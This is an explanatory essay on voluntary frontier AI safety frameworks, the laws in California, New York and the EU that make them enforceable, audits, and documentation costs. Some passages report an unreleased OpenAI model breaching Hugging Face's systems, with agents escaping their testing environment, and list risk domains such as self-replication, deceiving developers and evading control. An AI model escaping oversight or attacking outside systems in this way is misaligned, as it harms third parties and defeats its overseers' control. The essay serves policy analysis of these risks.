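# Voluntary AI safety frameworks: paperwork, de facto regulation and outside verification

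## What frontier safety frameworks say and why they resemble checklists

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Frontier models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. The risks include help with biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Companies write these documents themselves and adopted the first ones by choice, though California and the European Union now have rules that refer to them. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework.

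Most frontier safety frameworks rest on a conditional promise. The developer picks a dangerous ability, describes the level at which that ability would call for stronger protection, tests its models for it, and commits to certain safeguards, or to a halt, once a model reaches that level.

### Origins

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In October 2023, days before hosting an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government issued non-binding guidance titled *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. It described nine areas of good practice, including model evaluations, security controls and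 "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for the conditional scheme above.

OpenAI (2023) released a beta version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's framework on May 17, 2024. Four days later, the UK and Republic of Korea governments published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary pledges from sixteen organisations: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM, Inflection AI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In eight numbered paragraphs, the signatories pledged to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds at which a severe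 risk becomes intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy the model at all. Companies therefore had a numbered list to answer when they wrote their frameworks, which probably helps explain why the frameworks look alike.

Four more companies signed later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Six of the original Seoul signatories are not on that list (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai).

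### The usual parts

METR compared the twelve documents and found nine recurring elements.

| Element | What the developer commits to or describes | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the trained model's files against theft | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures that stop users from drawing on dangerous abilities | 12 |
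| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will not release a model | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building one | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When, and how often, tests take place | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight | 12 |
| Updates | How and when the company revises the document | 12 |

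The elements apply to particular risk domains, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Automated AI research is included because models that do expert research could speed up AI development. Some companies add autonomous replication (a model that copies itself to other servers and pays for them), mass persuasion, or models that deceive their developers. Cohere and NVIDIA give more attention to everyday harms such as unlawful discrimination.

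Within a domain, the thresholds determine which protections a model needs. OpenAI has two. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security during development. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The company runs evaluations to find out which threshold a model has reached. Their accuracy depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything the model can do, and testers who give up early will underestimate the model. A commitment to full elicitation is the least common element in METR's table, missing from five of the twelve frameworks.

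There are two broad kinds of safeguards. Deployment mitigations limit what users can do with the model, for instance by filtering out dangerous requests or restricting access to people the company has vetted. Weight security is meant to prevent theft of the weights (the numbers that training produces), since anyone who copies them can run the model without the filters.

A count like this records that an element is present but gives little indication of its strength. METR credited Anthropic with conditions for halting on the basis of version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025. Under that version, Anthropic could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough from the thresholds or if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. The current text (Anthropic, 2026) would earn the same credit, but its firm commitments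 to delay depend on competitors. Anthropic will hold back a highly capable model when, for example, it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In other cases, it "would strongly consider" a pause.

Companies revise their frameworks often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, is the ninth edition in under three years. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 17, 2026. That version added a new class of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level, in certain domains, according to an update to Google DeepMind's announcement of version 3.0 (2025). OpenAI's last full text is version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 15, 2025. After an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company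 said on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI was still using the framework in *Path to Astra*, where it applied the Critical threshold for the first time, to the cyber abilities of its model Astra. OpenAI (2026) keeps a separate Frontier Governance Framework for legal requirements and describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach.

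### Three ways to write a requirement

Suppose a company wants to commit to testing whether a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. One action it could list is to have people without laboratory training attempt planning tasks with and without the model before each release, and to record the difference. Anyone with the company's files can see whether the trial took place, but the trial may still have been a poor test. The participants may have had an afternoon when a real attacker would have had months, or the tasks may have left out the step where the model helps most.

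Or the company could write down a target outcome. For example, before release, testing must catch any model that gives a novice meaningful help towards a known biological weapon. Staff may then choose their methods, and must replace a test once it stops working. But nobody observes the outcome directly. A missed danger becomes known only when someone misuses the model, if ever, and until then a careful testing programme and a careless one have the same record of no known failures.

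The remaining option is to require the company to justify its judgement before release, by explaining in writing why its evidence shows that the model gives no such help and by answering objections. This works best for new models and new tests, because nobody has to guess in advance which test will matter. But somebody has to decide whether the explanation is good enough, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that what one actor considers good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

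Real frameworks mix all three, sometimes within a few lines. One row of a table in Anthropic's policy covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. One column describes the company's own plan, and much of it is a list: filters at least as robust as its first generation, access controls for trusted users, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards), bug bounties and threat intelligence. The next column gives the company's recommendation for the whole industry, which is that a developer "should make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. This recommendation combines a duty to argue with an outcome the argument must support.

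OpenAI's framework also combines outcomes with listed actions. Its High threshold for biology depends on whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help compared with the tools available in 2021, and its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so both are defined by outcomes. The framework also lists a required action, which is that an internal advisory group must review and approve each description of a threat. METR noted that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmark scores, which makes their frameworks closer to checklists. Google DeepMind, by contrast, defines its first biological threshold by the additional harm a model would be expected to cause.

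How closely a framework resembles a checklist is therefore a matter of degree, and it can change over time. The first edition of Anthropic's framework, in 2023, contained figures an auditor could have checked, such as the share of computing power to spend on elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and a threshold. The company dropped both in October 2024 because research kept making such specifics obsolete. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, having found that the shorter interval led teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. By 2026 it had concluded that lists of required safeguards for future models were "overly rigid".

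The same policy still contains many countable duties. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report (its periodic account of the dangers its models pose) every three to six months, disclose each redaction, and show the unredacted text to at least 200 employees. For future models, the policy has largely moved its checklist items from the safeguards to the procedures around them. Such items are worth keeping because staff can divide them up and outsiders can use them to compare companies, as METR did. But they are also the part of a framework that a company can most easily satisfy without making anyone safer.

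### Who knows what happened

However a company words its promises, the people who carry them out know far more about the result than anyone else. The staff who ran the biological weapons test, for example, know how hard they pushed the model, which versions they tried and which odd results they set aside. The public sees what the company chose to include in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's new Risk Reports are longer and meant to be franker, but GovAI judged that they "still largely rely on self-reporting".

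Governments have not necessarily done much better. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, four leading developers agreed to let outsiders test their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The gap also exists inside the company, all the way up to the board. At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors, receive the report and the decision only afterwards. They must give their approval when the case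 for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. Directors also receive the internal criticism of the report and quarterly updates on suspected breaches of the policy, but most of what they know about a test comes from documents written by people they are supposed to supervise.

Giving an outside evaluator access can inform the evaluator more than the public. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had deep access to the company's internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to describe what was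 missing. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it.

### Compliance and adequacy

An outsider who does get access can conduct two kinds of review. A compliance review checks whether the company follows its own framework. An adequacy review checks whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. In the biological weapons example, a compliance reviewer looks for the trial, its date and the signature of whoever approved the release, while an adequacy reviewer asks whether that trial would have exposed a dangerous model. Companies can follow weak frameworks fully or neglect strong ones, so passing one review is little evidence that a company would pass the other.

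The Seoul signatories undertook to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the adequacy of a framework and, separately, the company's adherence to it. Anthropic's policy also separates the two. About once a year, the company will commission a third party to check its main procedural commitments, with a "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In a separate external review of a Risk Report, the reviewer comments on the strength of the reasoning, says where they disagree and recommends ways to reduce risk. This is closer to an adequacy review, though it covers one report and not the whole policy. The policy requires an external review only when a heavily redacted report covers models past the company's threshold for automated AI research, or when the Trust asks for one.

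The distinction is clearest for listed actions. It is less clear for a duty to justify, because nobody can tell whether a company has made a "strong argument" without weighing the argument. A compliance reviewer who does not weigh it can still confirm that a document with the right title exists, but will learn almost nothing about the risk.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what the weighing adds. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer who only confirmed that Anthropic had written and published the section would have had no occasion to notice that disagreement.

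## How voluntary guidance comes to bind

A developer that breaks a purely voluntary framework risks criticism, but no regulator can fine it for the breach. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have started to change that, though not all in the same way. Older laws against deception also cover a company's statements about its safety work, including voluntary ones.

### What counts as de facto regulation

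De facto regulation is a text that nobody is legally bound to adopt, but that firms treat as binding because the consequences of departing from it are too serious. Those consequences must come from someone outside the firm, such as a regulator, court, customer or insurer. A guideline that firms follow because they find it useful is advice, not de facto regulation.

One way to distinguish de facto regulation from law and industry habit is to ask what happens to a firm that ignores the text. A firm that ignores a statute breaks the law, and so does a firm that ignores a standard written by private experts and incorporated into law. When a city adopts a model building code, for example, a builder who ignores the code breaks the city's law. A firm that drops an industry habit faces few consequences. For years AI developers published system cards largely because their rivals did and readers expected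 it, and a company that released a model without one could expect little more than complaints.

A text can move from one of these categories to another. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature declared that major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". It also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, so it made frameworks compulsory for the largest companies. It did something similar with system cards, by requiring developers to publish certain facts about each new frontier model and allowing them to do so in a system card.

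SB 53 also refers to outside standards without fully incorporating them. A large developer must describe how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. On its face, this requires the developer to explain its approach but not to adopt any particular standard, so a company that rejected a standard and explained why might well comply.

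### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California's SB 53 applies in full to a "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

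The law requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using models inside the company. The company decides where to set the thresholds and which safeguards are strong enough. If it then fails to follow its framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

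What a company must do to comply therefore depends on how it worded its framework. If it promised to run a biological weapons trial with untrained participants before each release and then skips one, the attorney general has a straightforward case. If it promised only "appropriate testing" for biological risks, the state must first persuade a court that the testing was inappropriate, and the company's experts will probably know more about the subject than any witness the state can call.

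The company may also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. The change does not need state approval. A company could weaken a safeguard and still comply with SB 53 if it published the new framework and its reasons on time.

A separate provision bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their catastrophic risks, how they manage them, or their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. According to a bill analysis for the California Legislature, amendments added this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

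It is somewhat unclear which document the attorney general could enforce. SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". OpenAI keeps its Frontier Governance Framework, which covers legal requirements, separate from its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law in December 2025 and continued to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. This separation lets a company put modest promises in the legal document and more ambitious ones elsewhere. It is an open question whether a court would accept the division, since the voluntary documents also seem to fit the definition. The ban on misleading statements would apply to the voluntary documents either way.

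A watchdog group has already claimed that OpenAI broke SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, but OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026).

New York has adopted much the same approach in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish frameworks and uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. The law firm Davis Polk notes that an office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and enforce certain provisions,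 while the attorney general will enforce others. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Both acts are statutes, so neither is de facto regulation. The frameworks they govern do not fit the definition either, because a large developer in California has a legal duty to have a framework and follow it, even though the company writes it.

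### A code that offers the easiest proof

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. It places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act states these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, describes in detail how to meet them.

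No company has to sign the Code. But under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, a provider may rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance until formal European standards exist, so a signatory knows in advance what sort of evidence the Commission will accept. A provider that does not rely on a code has to devise other means of demonstrating compliance and persuade the Commission that they are adequate. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must also take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine.

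The Code asks for a good deal of paper. Every signatory to its transparency chapter completes a Model Documentation Form covering matters such as the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use. The copyright chapter calls for a written copyright policy. For models with systemic risk, the safety and security chapter adds three more kinds of document:

- a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company assesses risks, which levels of risk it will accept and who is responsible for them;
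- a Safety and Security Model Report for each model, which describes the tests and safeguards and gives the company's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable;
- reports on serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on the harm.

Signatories send their framework and Model Report to the Commission's AI Office, which can therefore read material that the public may see only in summary, if at all. They must also keep supporting records for years. The extra work depends on how much of this documentation a careful company would have written anyway.

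The Code comes closest here to de facto regulation. Signing is optional, but a firm that declines must still meet all the Act's requirements, with less certainty about how to prove that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI all signed. Signing does not by itself show that they wanted to avoid the disadvantages of refusing, because some already had frameworks similar to what the Code requires. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so at least one company thought it could treat the rest as optional.

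Meta, which declined to sign the Code in July 2025, is a harder case for the definition. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta, which must show in some other way that it meets the same obligations.

Meta has openly refused the Code and so does not treat it as binding, which means that by the definition the Code is not regulation for Meta. That could change. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that companies outside the Code compare their own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and it warns that these companies may receive more requests for information. If Meta's lawyers decided it was safest to reproduce the Code measure by measure, the Code would govern the company's conduct without its signature. If Meta instead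 offered different methods and the Commission accepted them, the Code would be one of several ways to comply. Meta's documents and the Commission's response to them would help show which had happened.

The Commission could also remove the question by giving a code "general validity" across the Union through an implementing act under Article 56 of the Act. A code with that status would be much closer to a standard incorporated into law.

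### Laws against deceptive statements

A company can also become answerable for a voluntary promise by making it public. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the agency must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and was important enough to affect their choices. A false claim about safety testing could qualify. It is less clear that a pledge about biological weapons affects which chatbot consumers choose, and the FTC would have to argue that it does.

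Under this law, the FTC typically responds to a first deception by obtaining an order that tells the company what it must do. The company can then be fined if it breaks that order. Facebook settled an FTC complaint about its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating the resulting order. If the FTC treated AI safety pledges the same way, a developer might pay little for its first broken pledge but could face a large fine for a second.

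On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its models' July cyberattack on Hugging Face, using the state's own law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It was the first lawsuit by any state over the attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the testing environment. It also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A judge may therefore have to decide whether OpenAI followed its own policies, which is the same question a compliance review would examine.

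The complaint's caption cites two laws other than SB 53: section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, which begins the state's Unfair Competition Law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, on public nuisances. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* names the same two grounds. The state has therefore framed the case as one of unfair competition and nuisance, not as an action for SB 53's penalties. SB 53 could still matter to the unfair competition claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices and California courts let a plaintiff prove one by showing a breach of another statute.

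SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for civil penalties, while these older laws offer other remedies too. In this suit, the state wants a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. That is far below SB 53's maximum, although the total would depend on how a court counted violations.

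In its nuisance claim, California argues that unsafe testing exposed businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighs the testing's social value. This claim does not depend on OpenAI having promised anything, so a developer with no framework could face the same argument.

OpenAI disputes the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort since July to address the problem, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta accuses OpenAI of stonewalling his investigation, while Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.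 As of mid-November 2026, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

### Mandatory audits

The attorney general usually learns of a broken promise only after something has gone wrong or an employee has come forward. Under a mandatory audit, an outsider checks on a schedule, before any harm is known.

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have begun in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly. The final law does not require these audits. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each model, but it could disclose that none did.

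Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which makes audits mandatory starting in 2028. Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the auditors.

An audit duty also affects how companies write their safety frameworks. An auditor needs something definite to compare with the company's conduct, such as a date, a named test or a required signature, so companies that expect an audit have a reason to write promises in that form. This makes it easier to judge whether a company kept its promises, but not whether those promises were adequate.

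### Public pledges

The weakest instrument is a promise that a company makes in public without any law behind it. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for artificial intelligence.) As Infosecurity Magazine describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

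1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
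4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company remedies the problems.

The Accord has no legal force of its own, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to the National Law Review, it provides for no penalties, supervising agency or government certification. It also leaves open who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test and whether anyone outside the company will see the results.

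The Accord could still become binding in several ways. It says that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." SB 53 is some reason to take that possibility seriously, since California's lawmakers made a voluntary practice mandatory after finding that the leading companies had already adopted it. Reuters reports that some members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the developers of the most powerful models.

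The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the FTC might pursue a company that fails to keep its commitments, because the company made them in public. This seems most plausible where a company falsely claims to have an independent auditor, since that claim is about the present. A promise to appoint one, with no date attached, would be harder to call deceptive.

The Cato Institute also suggests that courts could come to treat the four layers as an industry standard. Someone injured by an AI model might then argue that a company without an outside auditor had been careless, even if it had never signed the Accord. In American negligence law, an industry's usual practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive. In a 1932 case about tugboats without working radios, a federal appeals court held that an entire trade may have been too slow to adopt a precaution.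 The Accord could therefore count against a company that ignored it without fully protecting one that followed it.

For now, the Accord looks more like an attempt to create an industry habit than de facto regulation. It would become de facto regulation if companies followed it because departing from it was expensive. The table compares it with the other routes.

| Route | Instrument | Duty | Enforcer and penalty |
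|---|---|---|---|
| Law that binds a company to its own text | California's SB 53 | Publish a framework on ten subjects and comply with it; make no misleading statements about it | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| Law that binds a company to its own text | New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a framework, broadly as in California | Attorney general and an office in the Department of Financial Services; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
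| Easiest proof of legal compliance | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | None to sign; the AI Act's duties apply either way | European Commission; for breaches of the Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Ban on deception | Federal Trade Commission Act | Do not mislead consumers on matters that affect their choices | FTC; usually an order first, then fines for breaking it |
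| Ban on deception | California's Unfair Competition Law | No unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | State attorney general, among others; court orders and up to $2,500 per violation |
| Mandatory audit | Illinois SB 315 | Undergo audits from 2028 | The state of Illinois, under the statute |
| Public pledge | White House Accord | Four layers of controls and audits, promised voluntarily | None of its own |

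### Whether enforcement weakens promises

Several of these routes may share a defect, because a company that is penalized for breaking its promises may respond by making weaker ones. This argument has four premises.

1. Companies write their own promises and can rewrite them.
2. The law punishes a company for breaking a promise but not for declining to make it.
3. Precise and demanding promises are easier to break, and easier to prove broken, than vague and modest ones.
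4. For at least some strong promises, the added legal risk is greater than anything the company gains by making them.

It follows that a company looking after its own interests will drop or dilute those promises once they become enforceable.

The premise that companies control the text is true of SB 53, which lets them revise a framework without permission. It is less true in Europe, where outside experts wrote the Code and signatories cannot edit it. The premise that only broken promises lead to punishment is partly right. California can penalise a company for leaving out a required subject, and the nuisance claim against OpenAI does not depend on a promise. But a company that covers each of the ten subjects in a few cautious sentences has probably limited what the attorney general can enforce under SB 53. The comparison between a required trial and "appropriate testing" supports the third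 premise.

The premise about cost is the hardest to establish, and a small model helps to show why. Let *c* be what it costs a company to keep a promise when the time comes. Let *q* be the chance that someone detects and proves a breach, *F* the fine and *R* the company's other losses from a proven breach, such as customers, staff and reputation. A company that cares only about money keeps the promise when

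*c* < *q*(*F* + *R*).

A higher fine raises the expected cost of breaking a promise, so the company keeps more of the promises it has made. But it can also make promising more expensive, because the company must expect to pay either the cost of keeping the promise or the expected cost of breaking it, whichever is smaller. Enforcement can therefore make promises both more reliable and less ambitious.

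A fine's effect depends on its size relative to the cost of keeping the promise. Suppose that a company has promised to pause a model, that pausing would cost it $200 million, and that the state has an even chance of proving a breach. A single $1 million fine then adds only $500,000 to the expected cost of breaking the promise, which would hardly deter the company from making the promise or persuade the company to keep it. If the promise is to publish a report on time, at a cost of $200,000, the same fine could be enough to make the company keep it. SB 53's penalties are therefore likely to have most effect on cheap procedural promises, unless a court counts many violations or the damage to the company's reputation is large.

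### The dropped pause pledge

Anthropic's policy is an obvious case to check for this effect. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if its models became dangerous before it had the required safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did, and replaced that pledge with weaker commitments that depend on competitors.

Anthropic gave other reasons. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It said that testing had often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others of the danger. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the strongest safeguards in the old policy might be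 impossible for any company to implement alone.

These reasons concern competition, politics and technical difficulty. The dates cannot show that legal risk also played a part. Anthropic had already removed precise commitments in October 2024, before California passed SB 53, so its promises could loosen without that law. By December 2025 it had given California a separate compliance document, which may have reduced the legal exposure from the voluntary policy.

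The rest of version 3.0 does not fit the argument neatly either. It introduced regular Risk Reports, which add dates and procedures that an outsider could check. A company whose main aim was to leave nothing enforceable would have had little reason to add them. However, the small model predicts roughly this pattern for a company facing modest fines, with procedural duties remaining while the most demanding promise depends on something other than the law. Anthropic's stated reasons would lead to the same pattern, so this case cannot show which explanation is right.

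### Why legal force can make a promise credible

The opposing argument is that outsiders have little reason to rely on a pledge to pause if the company can withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. Such a pledge is easy to keep while models are far from dangerous. It becomes hard to keep when the company has a powerful model ready and rivals are close behind, which is also when the public most needs the company to keep its word.

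A legal duty increases the penalty for breaking the promise at that moment. It also gives employees an authority to report violations to. Under SB 53, a developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for addressing critical safety risks who report a violation of the Act to the attorney general. In the model, protecting these employees raises *q*, the chance that someone proves a breach, which can matter as much as a larger fine.

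Law can also make a promise easier to keep by binding rivals to the same one. Anthropic's main stated objection to pausing was that competitors would carry on. A law that required every developer to pause under the same conditions would remove much of that objection, at least where the law applied. SB 53 instead holds each company to its own framework. If one company promises to pause and another does not, SB 53 makes only the first company's position harder.

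This suggests that if companies might weaken their promises, it is less because the promises are enforced than because each company chooses what to promise. A legislature could set minimum content that every company must include and leave companies free to promise more, though they would still have a reason to stay close to the minimum. But lawmakers would then have to decide what counts as adequate testing and adequate safeguards for models that do not yet exist. A precise minimum could become obsolete as quickly as the figures Anthropic removed from its own policy, and a loose one would invite Hochul's objection to the first RAISE Act, that companies could not tell what the law required of them.

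## What documentation costs and when it is worth it

Most rules that apply to safety frameworks work partly by making companies write things down. Some of these records help the people who build and test a model. Documentation burden is the time, money and attention a company spends producing and reviewing records beyond what the safety work needs.

### Records that people use

An engineer who wants to know why a colleague chose one filter over another six months ago needs a note of the choice and the reasons. An investigator trying to learn how a model came to attack another company's systems needs logs of what the model did and the name of whoever approved the test. A careful company would keep both records without any legal duty, so neither counts as a burden here. Rewriting the record of the same decision in a different format for another regulator does count, although the regulator may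 have good reason to want it.

A burdensome document is therefore not necessarily a waste. Outsiders may learn something important from a document that the company's own engineers do not need, and it is worth producing if what they learn justifies the expense. How often people read a record is a poor guide to its value. Most logs go unread, but they cost little to keep and may be the only way to reconstruct an accident.

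Sometimes a company cannot tell in advance which kind of record it is making. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and wrote a report explaining to its board and the public why it believed they met its standard. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that writing this report forced staff to gather information from many places and showed them where their defences were weakest. Later, when someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky helped write the report and works for Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge of its value. But if he is right, writing a document for outsiders also improved the safety work, and only part of the effort was a burden.

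### Where the time goes

Writing the documentation includes finding the facts, which may be spread across a dozen teams. In the internal review that follows, engineers correct the technical claims and managers decide whether they can vouch for them.

Legal clearance matters more now that SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law firm ZwillGen warns that developers may also need to make their existing safety documents more specific. Lawyers therefore have a reason to check sentences that an engineer might once have published without legal review.

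Companies have to duplicate work when several jurisdictions require similar facts in different forms. Anthropic already maintains a voluntary policy and a separate compliance framework. Standard templates can help. The European think tank interface describes the EU Code's Model Documentation Form as a user-friendly way to set out the required information. But a form saves work across borders only if other regulators accept it.

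Finally, documentation takes up employees' attention, and the value of that is the hardest to estimate. Karnofsky says that safety-minded employees often do much of the work that a safety policy creates, and that compliance can divert them from what should be their top priorities. If only three people at a company can run a difficult biological test and one of them spends an afternoon reformatting a report, the company loses testing time worth more than that afternoon's salary.

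### Estimates for AI rules

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that technical documentation and a quality management system would cost €360,000 per model. The Future Society, a nonprofit that favoured stricter rules, based this on a European Parliament draft of the AI Act that negotiators later replaced. It started from a European Commission estimate for high-risk AI systems, which put the documentation at €20,000 to €30,000 and the quality management system at about €330,000. The documents therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the total, and most of the money was for the organisation needed to produce them reliably.

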